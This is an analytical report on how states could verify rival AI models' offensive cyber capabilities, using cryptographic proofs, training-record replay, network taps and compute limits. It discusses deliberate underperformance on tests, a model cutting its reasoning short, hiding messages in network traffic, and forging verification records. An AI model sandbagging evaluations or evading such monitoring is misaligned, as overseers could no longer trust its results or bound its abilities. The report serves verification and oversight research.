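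FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, appears to have proved inference for the largest complete language model so far. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies a similar method to the larger DeepSeek-V3 but gives timings only for selected components. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip. It proves requests in batches to reach that speed, so a single request would take longer than the 9 seconds in the table.

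FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster than an earlier system, VerInf. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Llama model, according to Anthropic's report as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). As recently as April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights.

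Generating a proof still adds an overhead of 72 to 94 times the GPU time the model usually takes to read a prompt, according to Help Net Security. Reading a prompt takes less time per token than writing a reply, so the overhead would be smaller for text the model writes itself.

FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, so B would learn the size of A's model. Infobae adds that the time A takes to produce a proof might also leak something about the weights, a risk Anthropic left for later work. Anthropic used Lean, a program for checking mathematical arguments, to verify the design's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge, but it does not guarantee that the design, the Lean version and the fast software match exactly. B could solve part of this problem by writing its own checking program, since checking a proof requires no secrets.

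### What would one attempt at the range cost?

AISI allows 100 million tokens for an attempt at the 32-step range. One H100 proving 110 tokens a second would need about ten and a half days to prove them all. At the speed South and colleagues measured in 2024, proving the same number would have taken about 8,800 years, even for a model more than a million times smaller.

FlashProve works on at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so the attempt would need nearly 98,000 proofs, totaling 1.8 terabytes. Checking them one after another would take B 19 days. But a single processor thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so a 24-thread computer with enough memory could check 24 at once and finish in about a day.

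A's model might be bigger than Maverick. GLM-5, for example, uses about 40 billion weights for each token, compared with about 16 billion for Maverick. If proving time grew in proportion, proving an attempt would take about 26 days on one chip. A can prove different parts of a finished transcript in parallel, so a hundred chips would take about six hours. A state could afford either.

These estimates don't account for the model's need to refer back to its earlier steps. A thousand tokens is only a page or two of text, and a model at step 20 of an attack may need a password it found at step 3. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens at once, which takes 398 seconds, so 100 million tokens would take 28 days on one chip. At 16,384 tokens, about half the work is attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, and attention takes more work per token as the text gets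 longer. With 131,072 tokens at once, an attempt would take about four and a half times as long, or roughly four months, and the calculation would not fit in the memory of Solberg's chip.

Sable also isn't zero-knowledge. Like the small example, it reveals a few facts about the weights with each proof, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights. One attempt at the range, split into pieces of 4,096 tokens, would need more than 24,000 proofs. A therefore could not safely use Sable for even one attempt, though doing so would cost only about $1,600 at the prices Solberg quotes.

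A would have to carry out the attack with the whole-number version of its model, because it could not prove an attack already made with the ordinary version. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies written by the ordinary Llama model matched the whole-number version's top-ranked token at every position. The whole-number version may still be nearly as capable. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 had the same top-ranked next token as the original only 86 per cent of the time, but scored 1.4 percentage points lower on MMLU. As with a rounded copy tested in an enclave, a successful attack would still prove a lower bound on A's capability, but a failed one would prove little.

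FlashProve's strictest check accepts only the model's most likely next token, so if the range also behaved the same way every time, repeated attempts would all be identical. Sable can prove random choices that follow from a given seed. B could help choose the seed so that A couldn't try thousands in private and submit the one that gave the best result.

### The network is outside the proof

All these figures cover only the model's computation. A proof of inference shows that each command came from the committed weights and the text the model had read, but not that the network's replies were genuine. If A ran the network, it could invent a reply containing the administrator's password, and the proof of the model's next command would still be valid. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking the replies of commercial models, explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from its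 guarantees.

A could also try to prove how the network behaved. South and colleagues faced a small version of this problem with HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short programs and the tester runs them. It was simple enough to prove that a model wrote a program, but proving that a secret program worked would be much harder, because the proof would also have to cover running it. The proof of the Heartbleed flaw took about a day to cover 1.3 million steps, while each computer on a cyber range can run billions of steps a second for hours. Newer proof systems for ordinary programs are faster, but a network of Windows machines is far more complicated than the programs in HumanEval.

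The states could instead leave the network out of the proof and agree on who runs it. The operator would sign each reply, and A would prove that each command followed from the signed replies. But the operator can read the commands, so B could still learn A's methods if it ran the network.

The range could run in an enclave to keep the commands secret. B would then have to trust hardware again, but A would risk much less than if it put its whole model in an enclave. If the enclave failed, B would get a record of one attack, which would not let it run the model.

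The scaffold needs similar care. Song's design lets a company keep its instructions to the model secret. That is reasonable for a commercial product, but in a hacking test A could use secret instructions to give the model a plan of attack written by A's analysts. B should therefore insist on an agreed scaffold and require proof that everything else the model read came from the range. Scoring is easier to include in the proof if it only involves comparing two hashes, as on Zero Energy.

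### A valid certificate for a bad model

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when a model's owner knows the test in advance. Most published schemes for certifying secret models prove how a model performs on a fixed set of test data. Anyone relying on the certificate also assumes the model will perform similarly on new data of the same kind, which the cryptography does not guarantee.

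Even when the proof is sound, an owner who sees the test data before committing to a model can prepare training data that makes the model pass the test and behave badly elsewhere. In one of Luck and colleagues' experiments, a model was certified as over 99 per cent accurate but scored below 30 per cent on new data from the same source. Similar attacks worked on certificates of fairness and privacy, and simple statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not expose them. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable, though some of the six were described too vaguely to be certain.

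Luck and colleagues fix this by testing the model on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The owner first commits to the model, and the auditor then draws fresh test data. They prove that a model that passes this test will also have the certified property on other data from the same source, within a small margin of error. They consider a scheme unlikely to be secure if it uses public test data, or reuses data that the owner has largely learned from earlier audits.

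A could easily publish its commitment before B reveals any tasks, but supplying fresh tasks would be harder for B. A's computers have to read the tasks to run the model and produce the proof, so B could use each set only once. A range as demanding as Zero Energy takes months to build, so B could not produce a new one for every test. In principle, running the model on encrypted tasks would keep them hidden from A, but Bicakci judges that method too slow for language models by several orders of magnitude.

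The guarantee also covers only data from the same source as the test data. Image tests can use a random sample from a large collection, but nobody has a complete collection of company networks to sample fairly. South and colleagues write that a certified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", so even a perfect proof that A's model completed one simulated network would leave B to judge how much that network resembled its own.

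A proof cannot show that the model performed as well as it could, and neither can an enclave's signed record. Song's guarantees do not cover a milder form of this problem, in which a model deliberately cuts its reasoning short.

### Would proving a sample be enough?

A could save most of the computing by proving only randomly chosen parts of a run. It would commit to all the intermediate numbers first, so it couldn't correct them after learning which parts B would check. Song's system works this way and also checks the ordinary decimal version of a model, allowing for small rounding differences, so A would not need a whole-number version.

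The amount of computing saved depends on how much cheating B is willing to miss. With Song's default settings, 315 samples are enough to catch large-scale cheating almost every time, but an owner could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that share to 10 per cent takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much computing. Song published the design as a single-author preprint and ran most of the complete tests on models with at most 4 billion weights.

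These limits make sense for a customer who suspects a company of using a cheaper model, because the company has to cheat on a large scale to save much money. They are much less useful to B. An expert who wrote only 1,000 of the 100 million tokens in an attack might supply the one exploit the model couldn't find. A random sample of 2,073 tokens would include at least one of the expert's tokens only about 2 per cent of the time.

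Other shortcuts give up some secrecy or require trust in hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that takes milliseconds where zkLLM takes minutes. It checks a few randomly chosen paths through the network, but each proof reveals the weights along those paths. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the owner records the numbers that pass between blocks of layers. The customer later picks some blocks at random, and an enclave recalculates them. The enclave can be small because it doesn't have to hold the whole model, but B would have to trust it.

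| | Full proof | Proof of random samples | Test in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| What B has to trust | The cryptography and the checking software | The same, and that any cheating was too large to miss | The chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine |
| Who can read B's tasks | A | A | Nobody, unless the enclave fails |
| Extra computing for the model | About 70 to 95 times, for FlashProve | Roughly proportional to the number of samples | Usually 5 to 7 per cent |

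Scaramuzza and colleagues compare these approaches for company audits and conclude that full proofs are best suited to audits on demand, where someone wants strong evidence about a particular result. For a service that answers a constant stream of requests, proving a random selection takes less computing. Their experiments used models no larger than a small image classifier, but the reasoning also applies to A and B, because the two states would need only a few tests, each important enough to justify weeks of computing.

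They could also combine an enclave with a full proof. The enclave would run the whole-number model on B's tasks and keep the tasks secret until the test was over. A would then receive the transcript and prove the model's part of it, using South and colleagues' approach of predicting first and proving later. Even if A forged the chip's signature on a made-up transcript, A would still need committed weights that produced every command in it.

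## Can a state prove how its computers were used?

All the methods so far test a model that A has chosen to present. B could also check the work A's computers did to train or run a model. A record of training could show how much computing went into the model and what data it learned from. A record of inference could show which model A runs from day to day, which would support the identity claim.

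### Checking a training record

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for rival states to check each other's large training runs. In each training step, the computers show the model a batch of data and adjust its weights slightly. A would keep a record of the code and settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints saved along the way. A would commit to this record by giving B only hashes of it.

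B then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. On isolated machines that both states trust, a program starts from the earlier checkpoint in each pair, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The two never match exactly because of tiny hardware differences, so the program allows a small gap. If A had trained on other data, the gap should be too large. B learns only whether the record passed.

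A could try to invent a record that ends at the right weights. For example, it could start from "random" weights that were already close to the finished model, or arrange the data so that each step moved the weights where it wanted. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes blocking both tricks by calculating the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the data. If A changes one character of the data, it gets completely different starting weights and a completely different order, so it can't work backwards from the result.

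Choi and colleagues also found a way to check every segment with little computing. A model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than text it has never seen. B can therefore take a small sample of a segment's data and test whether the next checkpoint predicts it unusually well. If B samples 1 per cent of the data, the checks take about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the training itself. In experiments on GPT-2, with 124 million weights, the checks detected invented checkpoints, records that joined two different runs, and data that the trainer had claimed but not used.

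The checks can't find extra data, because B doesn't know what to look for. Repeating the right segment would reveal it, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. Their method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because that data doesn't exist until training is under way. Both gaps matter to B because A could teach a model to hack by adding a small set of exploits to its ordinary training data, or by letting it practise on simulated networks.

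### How many segments should B repeat?

Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original training, so B has to rely on a sample. Suppose a record has 30,000 segments, A has falsified 300 of them, and B repeats a random 1 per cent. Each falsified segment has a 99 per cent chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 300 are left out is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 per cent, so B catches at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

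This result holds only if A commits to the record before it can know which segments B will choose. It assumes that repeating a falsified segment always exposes it. If that works only half the time, B's chance of catching A falls to 78 per cent. It also assumes that A needs to falsify hundreds of segments. If ten are enough, B's chance of catching one is below 10 per cent. The record must also be complete, since B can't sample work that A never declared.

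Honest segments must also pass. If one in a thousand fails because of a technical fault, B's 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm about 26 per cent of the time. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* points out that a mismatch caused by a cosmic ray looks the same as one caused by cheating. A could therefore blame its cheating on a fault, and B could wreck an agreement by treating every fault as cheating. The states would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

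### Can cryptography prove the training?

A zero-knowledge proof of training would cover every step without revealing the data or the weights. But it would have to cover more than a proof of inference, because each training step also calculates and applies changes to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that takes about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' small GPT-2 run would take about six months.

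Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by leaving out the training. Despite its name, zkLLMPoT ("PoT" stands for "proof of training") proves only how a finished model scores. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations on 512 tokens took 131 seconds. B would get a useful proof of a test result but learn nothing about how A trained the model. No published system comes close to proving the full training of a leading language model.

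### Why the same model can give two answers

Checking inference is easier. A program feeds the recorded text back into the model and checks whether the model would have written it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is often three to five times faster than generating the text, because the model can process many tokens at once.

The obstacle is that a model can give different answers to the same question, even on the same kind of chip and with all deliberate randomness switched off. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A computer that keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. The order in which an AI chip adds numbers depends partly on how many other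 requests it is handling. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one large model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs.

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", allows for this noise. To choose a token, common software adds a random number to every candidate's score and picks the highest total. These numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If B's checking program has the seed, it can recreate them, so an honest run should differ only because of rounding. The program also uses the recorded text at every position, so one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons.

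In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. When a token doesn't match, DiFR measures how far its total falls below the highest total. Rounding error usually produces smaller gaps than a different model does. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy whose weights had been rounded to four bits. A second version, which compares compressed fingerprints of the model's activations, needed only two tokens.

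The largest model in these experiments had 30 billion weights. When the two sides used different chips, the standard score could not reliably detect the smallest changes to that model, such as slightly more randomness in its choice of tokens. Rival states could reduce this problem by checking the work on the same type of chip that did it.

Only the version with the seed would help B detect a human operator. A could have an expert write a command, run the model over it and record genuine activations. But if B knows the seed, it can see that the model would have chosen different tokens. B could check all 100 million tokens of an attempt at the 32-step range, since replaying them takes less time than the attempt did. Rounding might cause up to 2 million mismatches, so B would have to look for unusually large gaps. A thousand tokens written by an expert would probably stand out, although the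 faults Karvonen and colleagues planted were of a different kind.

### Recording what goes in and out

Replaying a run is little use if A can choose which runs to show. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every cable that connects a group of AI computers to the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic and send B only the hashes, while A keeps the traffic itself. B can later pick some hashes and require A to supply the matching data to a sealed facility, which replays the work. If A had secretly run another model, that model's answers would have left through a tapped cable, and the declared model would not reproduce them.

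A could still try to hide messages in the timing of its traffic or in the technical labels attached to each data packet, so the design includes a gateway that removes these hidden signals. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the taps' upfront cost would be less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. This estimate covers only taps on the cables to the outside. Traffic between machines inside is far heavier and harder to tap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers taps on the connections of individual chips very difficult to install, but warns that taps farther from the chips may reveal less.

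The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's design, discussed earlier for its small security devices, combines taps with replay. In a sealed room at A's site, each state's own computer replays the samples B has chosen, and the two results must match. The system should fit existing AI hardware, take weeks or months to install and cost less than a tenth as much as the machines it monitors. It depends on guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that every cable has a tap. The design is still a working draft, and its author asks experts to point out errors.

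### Chips that report on themselves

Shavit's design puts the recording inside the AI chips. Built-in software would pause each chip at random moments and save a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes and ask A for the training record behind each one. The table gives Shavit's estimates for a state with 100,000 chips, each saving a hash about once every ten days. The inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end.

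| Size of the training run | Operations | Chip inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 |
| Projected larger model | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 |
| Projected much larger model | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 |

Large training runs are easy to catch because they leave hashes on many chips, but small ones are nearly impossible to catch. Extra training in hacking could take a run only a hundredth the size of GPT-3's, which would occupy 36 chips for about a day. Catching a run that small would take about 2.4 million inspections a year, or 24 for every chip the state owned.

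Shavit suggests that chips could also enforce limits, perhaps by running only code that a server trusted by the verifier had checked and signed. He notes that Nvidia once used built-in software to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. Chips that enforce limits would have the same weaknesses as enclaves if A could tamper with them or had power over their manufacturer. Shavit relies on inspectors to find any physical damage.

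The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's paper argues that researchers should largely give up on building AI chips that two rival states can both trust. It cites an attack that alters a chip's chemistry during manufacture without changing its visible layout, so the sabotage is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to the paper they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This is a good reason to prefer taps, which each state can check against its own devices.

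### What exists in 2026

DiFR's software is public, and the checks by Choi and colleagues have worked on small models. Shavit's self-reporting chips and the institute's complete system exist only as designs.

Two pilot projects are meant to combine some of the parts. The engineering company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building one with network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It is also working on ways to hash network traffic, measure power use and wipe a machine's memory, but the article gives no results.

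Lucid Computing's testbed uses two servers with eight H100 chips each. It will check where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. An outside team plans the attacks, in which the attackers will try to fake the signed reports and power readings, hide network traffic and tamper with the hardware. Lucid has given the project 18 months and promises to publish failures as well as successes.

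One of Lucid's targets is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 per cent. That would be a good result for a pilot, but a data centre with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 10,000 chips within that margin. At full speed, those chips could repeat PaLM's training every three days. Lucid says that the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

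Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They find that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, in some cases with existing hardware. But they expect other agreements to need major investment. Lucid reports that Amodo's review of the field rated the security of replay servers, the checking of tap installations and physical security as "not on track". Attack tests of replay systems had not started.

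### Does a computing limit also limit hacking?

Suppose all this worked, and A proved that it had never used more than a certain amount of computing for training. The best argument for treating that amount as an upper bound on hacking ability is that a model can fail a hacking test on purpose but can't change how much computing went into its training. Shavit describes total training computation as an indicator of what models can do. If A's largest run had used a hundredth of the computing behind the leading models, B would have good reason to doubt that A had built an equally capable model from scratch. The record could also show whether the training data included exploits.

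However, A could start with a model that someone else has already trained. Z.ai would have needed about 7 × 10²⁴ operations to train GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, since training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. A can download GLM-5 without using any of its own computing budget. It could then train the model further on hacking tasks, or use distillation, which means training it on the answers of a stronger model. The gap between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview suggests that later training can make a real difference.

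Better methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over time. Shavit acknowledges this, and also that researchers can't reliably predict a model's abilities from its training budget. For B, these objections outweigh the argument in favour, so B shouldn't rely on a proved budget alone, though it could support other evidence that A's model is weak.

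A limit on inference is more likely to be useful, because every attack uses some inference. At the earlier estimate of just over two hours on one chip per attempt, 10,000 chips could in theory run about 108,000 attempts a day, and 100 chips about 1,080. If B fears that A could attack every hospital and bank in the country at once, proof that A is using no more than 100 chips for inference would be reassuring.

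A limit on A's computing would reassure B much less if B feared a single attack on its power grid. In AISI's hypothetical example, halving an attack's token budget lowers its chance of success by only about five percentage points. The same cut in A's total computing would halve the number of full-length attempts it could make. A could also copy the model's weights to machines outside the monitored site, and Shavit notes that even consumer graphics chips can run a trained model. So even if A kept to the limit, it would mostly restrict how many networks A could attack, and B would still need other evidence about the strength of the network defences A could overcome.

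## Can a state prove that its model cannot do something?

If A claims that its model can't complete the 32-step range, its only direct evidence is a record of failed attempts. One success is enough to prove an ability, but a failed attempt shows only that the model did not succeed that time, with that scaffold and token budget.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about the tested configuration unless it also explains how the testers elicited that ability. This matters a great deal when the model fails a test, because A could use a better configuration the next day. It matters little when the model succeeds, since A needs only one configuration that works.

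### What a run of failures is worth

If A's model has a chance *p* of finishing each attempt, and the attempts are again independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* failures, B can rule out with 95 per cent confidence any success rate that makes this chance less than 5 per cent, which means any *p* above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). After ten failures, B can rule out success rates above 26 per cent.

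| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Cost at $168 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $1,680 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $5,040 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $16,800 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $50,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $504,000 |

These limits are one-sided, unlike the intervals given earlier for AISI's scores. With more than about 30 attempts, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts. The price is the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, where every counted attempt succeeded. Failures might cost more, because a model that is stuck can keep going until its tokens run out, but a state could still afford the number of attempts in any row of the table.

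Even a 1 per cent success rate could be dangerous. At the earlier estimate of 1,080 attempts a day on 100 chips, A would succeed about 11 times a day. B therefore has to decide before the test what rate it can tolerate.

Failures can still be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that the strength of this evidence depends on how often a capable model would have succeeded in the same test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts, so if A's model tried its best and failed ten times, B could be fairly sure that the model was weaker than Astra in that set-up. If even capable models succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, ten failures would be almost no evidence that A's model was weaker.

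Kaur recommends a positive control: running the same test on a model known to have the ability and reporting how often the test reveals it. B could use its own best model. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A's model has the ability, and the control suggests that a full round of testing would reveal it 90 per cent of the time. If the round finds nothing, B's estimate should fall to about 9 per cent. If the round would have revealed the ability only half the time, the estimate should fall only to about 33 per cent.

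Attempts that resemble each other also count for less than the table suggests. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts in each group of similar ones and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. If B made 25 attempts on each of 12 networks, with a correlation of 0.1, its 300 attempts would count as about 88 independent ones, and the limit would rise from 1 per cent to 3.3 per cent. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate, and that an expert who makes a hundred probes, adapting each to the one before, has carried out only one trial.

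### What the calculation leaves out

The table applies only to the set-up that B tested. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could complete the 32-step range with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million tokens, B could have watched Mythos Preview fail 300 times and concluded that its success rate was below 1 per cent. That would have been true at 10 million tokens, but the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at 100 million.

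The longer a task would take a skilled person, the more tokens a model needs to do it. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes a model millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. A cap on tokens therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and these are probably the ones B fears most. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model went from completing 40-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time to completing tasks of about 4 hours at the same rate. For the strongest models, the length rose from about 2 hours to 14.

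Other tests have found smaller effects. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget gave one model a negligible improvement on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose unevenly with spending, but that extra spending made no meaningful difference on a set of defensive tasks. AISI found that more tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works.

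B can at least check whether the score had levelled off before the test ended. If it was still rising, the score is only a lower bound. But a score that levels off with one scaffold may rise again with another.

A's analysts could also help the model. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gave models different levels of hints and tested them on simulated networks. GPT-5.5 solved 19 per cent of the web-hacking tasks on its first attempt when it had no hints, and 36 per cent when it was told which web addresses were vulnerable. A might truthfully say that its model can't complete an attack alone, even if the model and one analyst could complete it together.

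### How much does better elicitation add?

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight hours on one H100 chip, which cost less than $36. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, and allowed no help from people or stronger models. The original agent solved an average of 58 per cent of 36 tasks from a high-school competition. The improved agent solved over 40 per cent more tasks than the original, which works out at over 80 per cent of the total.

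In the most effective method, the model read the record of each failed attempt and rewrote its own instructions before trying again, with its weights unchanged. Some of the gain came from having several tries, but rewriting the instructions worked better than repetition alone. The researchers also had the model redesign its scaffold and, separately, fine-tuned it on 33 of its own successful runs. Both raised its scores on tasks it had not practised on.

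These gains may be smaller in a real attack. A live network might lock an account after a few wrong passwords, so the attacker can't always start again. But A could build a copy of the network and practise on that.

OpenAI researchers found much less room for improvement in the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing, and trained the model on 264 hacking challenges using OpenAI's best training methods. Its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. It never succeeded on any of five cyber ranges without hints, before or after the training. Other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

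Wallace and colleagues explain that most of the model's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon, which had little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in those general skills. The results helped OpenAI decide to release the model, so the company had an interest in a low score. But the paper lists reasons its estimate may be too low, including a simple scaffold and a lack of training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

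The Qwen model may have improved more because its developer had trained it less for this kind of work. If so, further elicitation adds little once a developer has got the most out of a model. B can't easily tell whether A has done that.

### Why A's motive matters

If A wants to look strong, it will elicit the model's best performance itself, with its best scaffold and as many tokens as the rules allow. But A benefits from doing this badly if it wants to look weak. Without forging anything, it can hold the model back, as it could in a contest, or propose tasks that it knows the model will fail.

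Companies face a milder version of this conflict. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable hacking risk. They warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly. A company might suffer if it released a dangerous model by mistake, whereas A could gain an advantage in war if B underestimated A's model.

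AISI has found that an owner can sometimes make a model underperform on tests. Testers can't reliably detect this, so *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that behavioural tests set no upper bound on a model's abilities unless the model cooperates. More attempts wouldn't help, because the same cause could make every attempt fail. In the earlier example, if a round of testing had only a 20 per cent chance of revealing a deliberately hidden ability, finding nothing should lower B's estimate only from 50 to 44 per cent.

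### Making an upper bound more credible

B could do the elicitation itself, since it has a strong incentive to find the model's full strength. It would choose the scaffold, tools and budget, and run the same procedure on its own model as a control. But A has had months to learn how its model works best, while B might have days. Goemans and colleagues note that states may also have private collections of software flaws that would make better training material than anything an evaluator has. B's experts might therefore get less out of the model than A's could. If B's tools were better than A's, B would also want to hide them, because the test would otherwise teach A how to make its model more dangerous.

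A could let B fine-tune the model inside a sealed environment. If a little training on hacking tasks made the model much more capable, B would know that the original score had been misleading. Goemans and colleagues consider fine-tuning useful evidence against hidden ability, but they warn that it can fail if the training examples don't suit the model. If the model didn't improve, that would therefore support A's claim but not prove it. The machine would also have to erase the fine-tuned weights afterwards, because otherwise A might end up with a model that B had made better at hacking.

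The states could also add a safety margin by requiring A's model to fail tasks much easier than the one B fears. AISI's results suggest the margin would have to be about sevenfold, the increase from 2 hours to 14. A model limited to three-hour tasks on a small token budget might manage 20-hour tasks on a large one. At AISI's February estimate that this length doubles every 4.7 months, a sevenfold margin equals about 13 months of progress. A would have to accept a limit more than a year behind the ability B feared, just to allow for the token budget. Allowing for better scaffolds and further training would require a wider margin.

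With a wide margin, B would also have to treat A's model as dangerous if it passed the easier tests, even if A was honest and the model couldn't complete the 32-step range. Easy tasks are an imperfect guide because AI models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but have little trouble with others that people find hard. No margin can make up for deliberate underperformance, since a model that hides its ability could be far stronger than its score suggests.

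Retesting would help catch honest mistakes. Each time researchers found a better scaffold or training method, B could try it on the weights A had originally committed to. If the score stayed low through several rounds, B could be more confident that the first testers hadn't missed something. A would have to agree to this in advance, and B would have to accept that a later test might overturn a result it had already relied on.

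### Proving restraint instead

A could admit that its model might be dangerous and offer to limit its use. B would then depend less on a test that A could have arranged for the model to fail. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI companies. A company's own tests give only a lower bound on what its model can do, so restricting access is a rational hedge if the company can't tell how much more other people will get out of it. But A could lift a restriction much faster than it could train a stronger model. An offer of restraint therefore raises the other problem that Fearon identified as a cause of war: states can't bind themselves to keep their promises.

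A could limit who has access to the model. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic did this with the stronger version of Mythos Preview, which it released to participants in Project Glasswing. B would then have less reason to fear that criminals or A's allies might use the model. But this would not reassure B about A's intelligence agencies, which would probably keep their access. B's companies might also lose a tool that could help them find and fix their own security flaws.

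A limit on deployment would restrict where the model runs or what A uses it for. For example, A could keep it on machines with no outside connection, and B could check this with inspectors and the network taps described earlier. The model couldn't then attack anyone directly from that site, and B might get some warning if A reconnected it. But the model could still build exploits there, and A's staff could take them off-site on a drive and use them elsewhere. A promise not to attack hospitals or power grids would be even harder to check. B would learn of a violation only after an attack, and might not be able to prove who was responsible.

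A limit on computing would be most useful alongside a test. Suppose the model fails all 300 attempts in a test, which puts its success rate below 1 per cent, and A has only enough computing for 100 attempts a day. B could then expect no more than about one success a day against networks like the one tested. If A had cheated on the test and the model could succeed every time, B would face up to 100 successes a day. That upper limit holds even if A cheated, provided A has declared all its computers.

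## Is the tested model the strongest one, and is the result still true?

A limit on computing reassures B only if A has declared all its computers. Similarly, a test covers only the model A submits, as it is that day, even if the tasks are fair, the machine is sealed and B's own experts do the elicitation. A could change that model the next day, keep a stronger one elsewhere, or train a better one over the following months.

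### Matching the tested file to the file in use

A sealed test can show that A submitted the file it had committed to. To support the claim that A also uses this model day to day, B must keep getting hashes from the machines that run A's model, because A can load a different file at any time.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, most of them at the research organisation RAND, describes how A's chips could supply this evidence. Each chip would sign certificates identifying the model and input that produced an output. Software that does a limited version of this already exists. But A could run an untested model and then delete the certificate, so the chip would have to record all its work in a way that A couldn't switch off. It would also have to recognise weights that A had disguised in its memory. If B didn't trust A's chips to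 do this, it could replay samples of recorded traffic instead.

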